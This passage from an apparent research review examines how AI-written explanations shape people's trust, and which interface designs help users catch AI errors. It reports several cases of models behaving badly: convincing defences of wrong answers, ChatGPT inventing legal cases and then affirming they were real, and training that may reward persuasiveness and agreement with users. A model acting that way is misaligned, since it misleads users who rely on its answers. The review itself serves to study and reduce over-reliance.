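In the exam experiment, arguments on both sides seemed to help people who mostly couldn't solve the problems, but here they made right and wrong answers look more alike to people who could already tell them apart. Someone who already knows the answer has little to gain from a clever argument and may abandon the right answer because of it.

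### Valid arguments from false premises

Danry and colleagues also asked whether the logic of an explanation matters. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose a false headline announces that the town of Milltown has banned bottled water, and an AI system defends it in one of two ways:

- "This is true because Milltown's tap water is among the cleanest in the country."
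- "This is true because the town council voted in March to forbid the sale of water in bottles."

The first argument is invalid, because a town can have clean tap water and still sell bottled water. A careful reader can reject it without looking anything up. The second is valid but has a false conclusion, so at least one of its premises must be false. Thinking harder about its logic won't expose the mistake. The reader would have to check the council's records to find out that the vote never happened.

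People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after invalid explanations than after valid ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that training in logic could help people resist misinformation. Such training might help with the tap water example, but it would not with the council vote example. It could even backfire if readers who have checked the logic feel they have checked the answer, though the experiment did not test this.

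The evidence that people noticed the bad logic is also weak. The experiment used only 28 headlines, each with a single false explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. The headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe. For true headlines, belief was also 0.31 points lower when the explanation was invalid. That difference could be chance, but these explanations argued that the headlines were false, so people who noticed the bad logic should have believed the headlines more, not less.

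A valid explanation does have one advantage for readers who can look things up, because it shows which facts the answer depends on. Checking the facts in an invalid explanation may waste their time, since those facts can be true without supporting the answer. For example, Milltown's tap water may well be excellent, and the mole in the dermatology study may well have been lopsided.

### Length and confident wording

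In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence, measured by the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. Users normally don't see these probabilities. The researchers recorded them for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and for GPT-4o on trivia. They then showed 301 participants the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct.

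To measure discrimination, Steyvers and colleagues compared every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often the right one had received more confidence. This share, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Model | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

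People scored a d′ of about 0.3, while the models scored about 1. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to people.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-3.5 got 55 percent right and PaLM2 got 50 percent. That result is less telling, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and participants had no obvious way to know that the set was unusually hard. This objection doesn't apply to the AUC, which depends only on whether people gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

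In a further experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that the models had been prompted to write with a given level of confidence and at one of three lengths. Each explanation began with a statement of confidence: sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

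People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (Bayes factor 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it did not). They were also more confident after short explanations than after answers without reasons, and the evidence for this was stronger, with a Bayes factor above 100. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability and is 0.5 at chance, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons.

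The longer texts usually contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Padding a single reason with empty phrases might raise confidence less. The researchers also didn't vary fluency separately, for example by giving the same reasons in smooth and in clumsy prose. The results fit Steyvers and colleagues' view that people read shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy, but they would also fit readers who weighed every sentence and found the additional reasons convincing.

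With all three models, people trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and that more than "I am not sure". The researchers had chosen the wording, so it didn't reflect how likely the model was to be right. GPT-3.5 could also produce doubts on request. It had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity, but when prompted to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

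But how confident an explanation sounds can also be informative. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's probability of being right, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that probability was low. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong than with ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

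### Trusting the explanation or one's own knowledge

In Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), *When AI Persuades*, 205 people rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how much they trusted AI answers to 40 questions, and said what their trust was based on. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and each came with an explanation that defended it. People said they based their trust on the explanation about 65 percent of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong.

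| What people said their trust was based on | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. Fan and colleagues point out that trust was much more sensitive to errors when people relied on their own knowledge, but nearly all of the difference comes from the right answers. People trusted wrong answers about as much in both cases. Knowledge seems mostly to have made people surer of answers they recognised as right, and did little to make them suspicious of wrong ones.

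These results are only correlations, because people chose what to credit and may have credited their own knowledge mainly on easy questions. No group saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, which would make the remaining ones harder to see through.

### High ratings for quality

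Developers often test explanations by asking people or language models to rate how plausible, coherent and easy to understand they are. An explanation can score well on all three without helping anyone make a decision. The ratings also depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a lay person may be convinced by the technical terms in a medical explanation, while a doctor would notice flawed reasoning.

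In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a method whose explanations had earned high ratings, usually above 4 out of 5. The explanations were for forecasts of how much electricity a household near Paris would use each week. They described in plain prose the output of SHAP, the method from the loan experiment that assigns each fact a share of the prediction. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and acted as the readers. The readers always saw the forecast and the SHAP values, whether or not they were also given an explanation. The table shows how often they were right.

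| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

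None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. But three of them favoured the explanations, and the confidence intervals are wide, so the experiments don't rule out a modest benefit.

The last row is the most worrying, because it shows that even a faithful explanation can reassure people about a bad answer. Lukassen and colleagues made the forecasts unreliable by altering the figures for earlier weeks, so that winter consumption looked too low and summer consumption too high. The explanations then described how the forecasting model had used these figures. An explanation might correctly report that the forecast for a week in January was low because consumption in the previous weeks had been low, without mentioning that this is odd for a house in winter.

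With explanations, the readers became more willing to call any forecast reliable, much like the AI judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment. They accepted more of both the reliable and the unreliable forecasts, and the bias measure, c, moved from about −1.1 to −1.6. Their ability to tell the two kinds of forecast apart hardly changed, with d′ at about 1.1 both with and without explanations.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation's content matters by giving the readers explanations from a different week. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. They may be right to conclude that any text raises confidence, whatever it contains, but the rise with mismatched explanations just missed statistical significance, and all of these differences are small. Cai and colleagues found that generic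 text did not make their AI judges more accepting. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently from language models, so their experiment is not yet evidence of how people would respond, though it is a good reason to test highly rated explanations on them.

### When the explanation does not report what drove the answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a chatbot can't look back at how it produced an answer, though a user who asks why it gave that answer may expect it to. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It produces an explanation the same way, with the question and its earlier answer as part of the input, and doesn't draw on a record of the calculations behind the answer. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem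 to describe.

Lawyers in New York submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. He treated the reply as a check on the first answer, but both came from the same source.

Sarkar's argument shows that a model's account of itself need not be faithful. It doesn't show that every such account is wrong, and he mentions a study in which models' own lists of influential words did about as well as LIME, a standard method for estimating which parts of an input mattered. Whether a particular explanation is faithful is therefore something to test. One common test removes whatever the explanation names as important. With a film review, it might go like this:

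1. Give the model the review "The acting was superb, though the cinema was cold" and ask whether it is positive or negative. The model answers "positive".
2. Ask which words led to the answer. The model names "superb".
3. Replace "superb" with a blank and ask again whether the review is positive.
4. Compare the answers. If the model still says "positive", its answer probably didn't depend on "superb", and the explanation looks unfaithful. If the answer changes, the explanation passes.

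Herrewijnen and colleagues explain why this test is unreliable for language models. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and removing a comma may change its answer, so the answer might change in the last step for reasons unrelated to "superb". A sentence with a blank in it also looks unnatural, and the model may refuse to judge it. The test can also miss words that mattered. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", either word may be enough for a positive answer, so removing one doesn't change the answer even though both mattered. Repeating each step many times, and removing unimportant words for comparison, would make the results easier to interpret.

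None of this shows that unfaithfulness makes people overconfident. That would require people to mistake an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one and trust the answer more as a result. There is some evidence for the first part. Participants in the exam experiment most often said they understood how the model had reached its answer when a different model had written the explanation afterwards. To test the second part directly, researchers could show everyone the same explanation and tell only half of them that a different model wrote it afterwards. If both groups were equally confident in the answer, faithfulness would matter less to readers than the reasons given.

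An unfaithful explanation can still help people check an answer. Sarkar gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas. A user who wants to add up last year's sales needs an explanation of what the formula does, and can compare that explanation with the formula and try the formula on a few rows. How the model came up with the formula hardly matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate.

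But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with this. Both claims can be right, because people use explanations for different purposes. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a woman's loan application and gives low income as the reason, when her postcode actually decided it. If she gets a better-paid job and applies again, the system will reject her again. The explanation may have been a good argument about credit risk, but she needed to know what would change the decision. The user of the spreadsheet formula only needs to know whether the result is right.

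### Training for approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers and choose the one they like best, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like it. This works well when people can recognise a good answer. But if someone has to choose between two wrong explanations of why a drug dose is safe, can't check either, and picks the more convincing one, the training rewards the model for being convincing.

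Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the models' training may be why the explanations in their experiment conveyed so little of the models' uncertainty. They cite research finding that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, who may then accept an explanation because it matches what they already believed. Training could plausibly make explanations overly convincing in these ways, but Steyvers and colleagues did not compare models with and without it.

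They also offer a hypothesis that doesn't involve human preferences, which is that once a model has stated an answer, the text most likely to follow is a defence of it, so the model writes one. Danry and colleagues relied on something like this when they had GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is FALSE because". The resulting explanations were often persuasive, even when the headline they called false was true.

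The two hypotheses suggest different remedies. If the problem is that models generate arguments for whatever answer they have already given, asking a model for the considerations on each side before it answers might help. If the problem comes from human preferences, the people who compare answers would need the time and knowledge to check them.

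## Ways of presenting AI answers that keep people checking

An organisation that buys an AI system usually has no say in how the developer trained it, but it can often decide what its staff see and in what order. It can hide the AI's answer until people have given their own, put sources next to the answer, or show arguments against the answer as well as for it. Most of these changes take extra time, and some mainly make people reject more answers, including right ones.

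### A drawn path and a highlighted word

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a large maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can take its word or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

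Now suppose the system labels a film review "positive" and highlights the words that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. Those words are in the review, and they are positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To discover that, the reader has to read the rest of the review, so checking the label means doing the whole task themselves.

Highlighting can work well for other questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights "born in Ulm" in an encyclopedia article, those words are enough to confirm the answer for anyone who trusts the encyclopedia. A drawn path doesn't answer every question about a maze. If the path goes through a wall, that route fails, but another may work. To check which of three exits is closest, the reader needs paths to all three.

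Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. They classed written explanations of logical reasoning questions as not letting people verify the answer, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions later seemed to help students correct its mistakes. The principle is therefore more useful for comparing two explanations of the same answer than for predicting whether a type of explanation will work. A designer can give a few people a wrong answer with each explanation and measure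 how long they take to find the error.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People who could check an answer may still decide not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat accepting the answer, checking it, and doing the task alone as three options, and suggest that people tend to pick whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

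For example, if each correct answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80 percent of the time, someone who accepts every answer earns an average of 40 cents per answer. Someone who catches and corrects every error earns 50 cents, so checking adds at most 10 cents per answer. If the payment is one cent, checking adds at most a fifth of a cent. If the payment stays at 50 cents but the AI is right 98 percent of the time, checking adds at most one cent. Better AI therefore gives people less reason to check, even if the few remaining errors would be disastrous for somebody else.

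Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, most of whom had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right about 80 percent of the time, and when it was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's chosen exit. The path made no difference in the smallest mazes. The researchers had predicted this, because solving a small maze is about as easy as checking the AI's answer. They had also predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

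Some participants saw the path written out as directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. The directions described the same kind of route as the drawn line but took much more work to follow. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the payment was raised from one cent to 50 cents per maze.

In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could easily be several percent. The software could also change the colour only because it already had information that the path was illegal. A real system with that information should withhold the answer instead of colouring it.

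In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made people less likely to accept its mistakes when the biography was easy to classify. This benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have made people more likely to accept mistakes.

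The two results are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. A large maze takes a lot of work but has a clear solution, and the drawn path removes most of that work. A hard biography might fit either a surgeon or a physician, and highlighting the word "hospital" doesn't help anyone decide. When a biography obviously describes a schoolteacher, though, a reader can see that the AI chose "professor" because of the word "university" and ignore the answer.

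Yao's master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026), also found no clear evidence that highlights protect people from an AI's errors. People judging news items ended up agreeing with about 61 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts, whether or not they saw highlighted words. They switched to wrong verdicts less often when the highlights appeared one at a time, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

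Many office tasks resemble the maze. A school timetable, for example, is hard to construct, but anyone can check whether it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. For such tasks, a display that makes the check quick is worth paying for. The display isn't working if people accept answers faster than anyone could follow the explanation.

### Arguments for and against

An explanation that supports only one answer does little to help readers think of reasons against it. An obvious remedy is to ask the AI to argue both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this by having 80 crowd workers each judge 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written to fool others, using information from Wikipedia, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune and how many moons it has.

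There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, as a stand-in for a search engine. The third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, without a verdict. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78 percent of the claims.

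The table shows how often, on average, people judged claims correctly. The d′ values, which measure how well people told ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones, are calculated from these averages.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
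| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

People who read an explanation took about one minute per claim and judged 74 percent correctly overall, while people who read the paragraphs took two and a half minutes and judged 73 percent correctly. A real search would probably take longer, because people would have to think of a query and choose between websites. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious and slowed down.

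Showing people arguments for and against raised accuracy by 21 points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on those it got right, both statistically significant changes. However, d′, a measure of how well people could tell right from wrong, was almost the same as with the one-sided explanation. This suggests that people mostly became less inclined to agree with ChatGPT rather than better at telling when it was wrong. Hiding the verdict may also have caused some of this change, which researchers could test by showing the verdict to both groups. In the exam experiment, where people saw the AI's answer, those who got arguments for and against accepted fewer wrong answers than those who got a one-sided explanation.

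People's comments suggest that in 42 percent of cases they chose the side that seemed more convincing, which is risky when a model can write convincingly for either. For example, ChatGPT supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by inventing that he ranks third in career wins, though it correctly ranked him fifth in its opposing argument. With access to Wikipedia, readers could have used this conflict to decide what to look up, but they had only the two arguments.

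In another 27 percent of cases, both texts supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other side. That gave readers a useful clue in 2023, but a newer model that can argue fluently for anything may not provide it.

If accepting a wrong answer were as harmful as rejecting a right one, the two-sided version would beat the one-sided explanation only if the AI were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. With ChatGPT's error rate of 22 percent, it would be worth using if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is true of many medical decisions and probably not of trivia. A designer should worry if people keep choosing the longer or more confident argument regardless of which is right.

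### Showing the sources

Sources give readers something to compare with the AI's explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw source paragraphs along with its explanation judged 43 percent of claims correctly, compared with 35 percent for people who saw only the explanation. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people agreed with fewer wrong trivia answers when the answers came with sources.

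When people with access to the source paragraphs reached the right judgment despite a wrong explanation, 64 percent of their comments credited those paragraphs. Among people who had only the explanation, the most common clue was a contradiction within it.

Sources are slow to read, and adding ChatGPT's explanation saved no time. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim. When ChatGPT was wrong, they also judged fewer claims correctly than people who had only the paragraphs. Si and colleagues conclude that the explanation adds nothing to the paragraphs. That is slightly too strong, because people with both did 8 points better when ChatGPT was right, and groups of 16 are too small to rule out a real benefit.

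Sources also tend to be least useful when the AI is most likely to be wrong. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for about four fifths of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80 percent of those claims, but on only 68 percent of the rest. People reading the same paragraphs were missing the same evidence, so it would help to let them search for themselves as well.

In an office, the most likely failure is that nobody opens the links to an AI answer's sources. Unopened links may even make a wrong answer look better researched than it is. The software can record how often people open the links, and a manager can check whether a few of the citations support the answer.

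### Thinking before seeing the answer

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a short "diagnostic time-out" to avoid settling on their first idea. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same approach to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the photographs it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. It might overlook the rice, for example, and suggest replacing the carrots.

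Some designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Three others tried to make people think first:

- People gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

This table shows what people chose as the ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong.

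| | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | 64% | 48% | – |
| Made a different mistake | 27% | 26% | – |

The improvement was large, but people still followed almost half of the AI's mistakes, and people without AI did far better on these photographs. Across all the photographs, accuracy was about the same for the two types of design, at 56 and 57 percent, so people who avoided more of the AI's mistakes must also have made more errors when it was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67 percent of those cases, compared with 72 percent when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

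The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which is best. Asking people to answer first has the practical advantage of recording when the AI changed someone's mind. Xu and colleagues' physicians also seemed to defer less when they diagnosed first, though that result is based on only a handful of people. But making everyone do the task unaided gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, while waiting adds 30 seconds per answer and a button adds almost no time.

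Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the more effective designs less, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the designs that made them think first as more complex, but did not rate them significantly lower for trust or for how much they would like to use the system, where the averages were 3.62 and 3.78 out of 5. The researchers did find that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. This correlation could arise because effective designs annoy people, or because people who distrust an AI are less likely to copy its mistakes.

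They also asked people how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped both halves of the sample find the right ingredient. For the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, success rose from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3 to 6 percent among the others. Only the first increase was statistically significant. These designs may mostly help people who like to think, but the six-point gap between the increases could well be chance.

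Someone in a hurry can easily defeat each design by typing anything as a first answer, reading email during the wait, or clicking the button every time without looking at the photograph. If first answers take two seconds and almost always change afterwards, people are probably treating the step as a formality.

### Warnings and statements of uncertainty

A simpler approach is to tell people that the AI might be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making readers more cautious in a study of 400 crowd workers. Each person answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be either good or bad.

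For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. For another, the display highlighted words the model had given a low probability. A third group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. A comparison group saw ordinary advice.

This table covers LSAT answers on which people had at first disagreed with the AI. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

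| Type of advice | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three changes reduced switches to wrong answers. Two of them, highlighting and leaving out the answer, also seemed to reduce switches to right answers, though those drops could be due to chance. None of the changes significantly improved overall accuracy. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance, which requires people to follow good advice as well as resist bad advice.

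The reminder was the exception, which is puzzling. It appeared on every answer, right or wrong, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers to doubt. It could still have helped by making them read more carefully, but they spent only about as long as people with ordinary advice. In the jar task, it did not significantly improve appropriate reliance.

There are good reasons to doubt the LSAT result. It comes from two questions, and it was the only significant improvement (p = 0.04) among a dozen comparisons of this kind. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, because one comparison where both groups had the same rate has a p-value of 0.5, and a two-sided test would give about 1. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08 for the LSAT result.

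The researchers' measure is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio can rise simply because people follow less advice. In the jar task, the researchers used three definitions of following advice, from any move towards the AI's number to adopting it almost completely. In the comparison group, the ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.32 to 1.45 as the definition became stricter, although the people and their answers were the same.

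Highlighting uncertain words doesn't reliably show which statements are doubtful. A model may give "argues" and "claims" similar probabilities because either would fit, so a highlighted word need not mark a doubtful statement. A model can also give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and took longer to read it.

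Leaving out the answer also slowed people down. In the jar task, it nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt, and many seem to have skipped the final calculation. Overall, people followed less bad advice but also less good advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict when advice takes more effort to use.

A statement of uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the AI is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. Matching the wording to the model's probabilities helped in Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference. Before showing confidence to users, a designer should check how often past answers were right at each confidence level. If those marked "90 percent sure" were right about as often as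 those marked "60 percent sure", the numbers will only mislead people.

The usual worry about constant warnings is that people stop noticing them. Bo and colleagues' experiment took about ten minutes, so it can't show whether a reminder still has any effect after a month. If people accepted more wrong answers over the first few weeks, that would suggest they had begun to ignore the reminder.

### Explaining the answer back

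The last procedure asks people to put the AI's answer away, then explain it in their own words or answer questions about it. Trying to explain the answer may show people what they don't understand, as it does when they try to explain how a zipper works.

In the loan experiment, explaining the AI model in writing clearly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present. Writing an explanation may therefore have little effect unless someone is going to read it.

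Lower confidence would not be enough, because people who become less sure of right and wrong answers alike will reject more of both. This is roughly what happened when Bo and colleagues made people work out the answer themselves. The loan experiment did not test whether people who had explained the model were better at catching its mistakes.

The wording of the request probably matters a great deal. Someone asked to explain why a mole is melanoma has to come up with reasons for melanoma, and may end up more convinced of a wrong diagnosis. Asking "What would you expect to see if this were harmless?" directs attention to evidence that could count against the answer. Comprehension questions have a similar weakness if people can answer them by copying. "Which warning sign did the AI mention?" only tests reading. A better question is "How common is that sign in harmless moles?", because the answer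 bears on whether the AI is right.

This procedure takes the most time. Several minutes of writing might be reasonable for a decision about surgery but not for the fortieth invoice of the day, so an employer could reserve it for a few important cases. If people's explanations mostly repeat the AI's phrases, or if people explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones, they are repeating the AI's answers without checking them.

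### Comparing the procedures

The changes in this table are in percentage points, measured against the AI's answer with an ordinary explanation unless the first column gives another baseline. The experiments used different tasks, so small differences between rows mean very little.

| Procedure | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that is quick to check, compared with the answer alone | Accuracy rose in large mazes | Fell in large mazes | Little for the reader | Good for mazes, thin elsewhere |
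| Arguments for and against, without a verdict | −14 | −21 | Two texts to read | Weak to moderate: 16 people per group, and hiding the verdict may explain part of it |
| Sources as well as an explanation | 0 to +2 | −6 to −8 | About 1.7 extra minutes per claim | Weak to moderate: two experiments agree, but either difference could be chance |
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking a button | About −5, estimated from averages | −16 | Up to 30 seconds, or the time to do the task alone | Moderate for the three together, weak for any one |
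| Reminder to verify | +5 | −12 | Almost none | Weak: two LSAT questions, no clear gain in the jar task |
| Highlighting uncertain words | −14 | −18 | Some extra reading time | Moderate for more caution, weak for better discrimination |
| Leaving out the final answer | −8 | −19 | Up to about double the time on the advice | Moderate for more caution, weak for better discrimination |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Better discrimination in one reanalysis | Better discrimination in one reanalysis | Almost none | Weak to moderate, and only if the AI's confidence is informative |
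| Explaining the answer back | Not measured in the loan experiment | Not measured in the loan experiment | 7 to 11 minutes | Indirect: ratings fell clearly only with a moderator |

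## When a group believes it understands because someone or something else does

Suppose a hospital team uses an AI system to predict which patients will stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. The team's pharmacist understands the drugs, the programmer understands the software and the statistician understands the error rates. But when someone asks why patients stop, each assumes that one of the others has looked into it. They overestimate what they know as a group, even though none of them overestimates their own knowledge.

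Testing people one at a time can also make a group look more ignorant than it is. Enough engineers working together can build an airliner, though none of them could build one alone. To judge what a group understands, a tester has to find out whether someone in it has each piece of knowledge and whether the others would go to that person.

### Glowing rocks and helium rain

People seem to feel that they understand something a little better when they hear that experts do. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, showed this in four experiments with natural phenomena invented so that participants couldn't already know about them. According to *You Understand, So I Understand*, people recruited online read short news items about discoveries such as triangular lightning, glowing rocks and humming stalactites. In some items scientists understood the phenomenon, and in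 others they did not yet. None of the items included an explanation. People then rated their own understanding higher when scientists supposedly understood the phenomenon.

The effect was small. Brown University (2016), where Sloman works, reports that the first experiment had 69 participants and that ratings were generally low, so most people knew they couldn't really explain a glowing rock.

In the second experiment, some items described scientists who had an explanation but were keeping it secret. Ratings did not rise for these items, so people gave higher ratings only when the knowledge was accessible, not whenever they read that somebody understood something.

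But as with internet searches, the higher ratings were not a mistake if people took the question to include what they could look up. Sloman and Rabb report that their third experiment ruled out two other kinds of explanation.

Fullerton, Sloman and Chan tested the effect in China and reported the same pattern in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*. *You Understand, So I Understand* examines the question in a fictitious court case, where people have to rely on an expert witness's understanding. But the original experiments were about human scientists, so they can't show that AI systems produce the same effect.

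### When shallow understanding is enough

Frank Keil, who helped to discover the illusion of explanatory depth, argues in *Folkscience* that people manage with a coarse understanding of the world because they can draw on other people's knowledge. As *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) explains Keil's view, people use the feeling of understanding to judge when they know enough to act. Trout also thought that people stop looking for explanations once they have this feeling, but Keil sees the advantage in stopping, since a complete understanding of anything would take far too long.

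To rely on other people's understanding, people have to keep track of who knows what and judge whom to trust. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) takes these two conditions partly from Keil's work. A driver who hears her brakes grinding can get help without knowing how brakes work, as long as she knows to go to a mechanic rather than a pharmacist. She can judge the mechanic by whether the grinding stops and by what her neighbours say about him.

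The first condition is hard to meet with a chatbot, which answers questions about brakes, taxes and drug doses in the same fluent style, so its users get few hints about where its knowledge runs out. The second condition may be easier to meet. If a hospital has checked an AI system's predictions against what happened to 5,000 of its own patients, it has a better record of the system's reliability than most drivers have of their mechanic's. But that record is only useful for the kind of question the hospital checked, so a good record of predicting which patients will stop taking their tablets is no evidence that the system can explain why they stop.

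### Why scientists may overrate what they understand

The philosopher Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to overestimate the depth of their understanding, even though most of them work by dividing knowledge and should be good at it. They have the same minds as everyone else, and their task is harder than the one in Keil's experiments. Participants in those experiments eventually read an expert's explanation, but no one can give a scientist the correct explanation of something that hasn't been explained yet. Journals also give detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often appear in a vague paragraph near the end of a paper.

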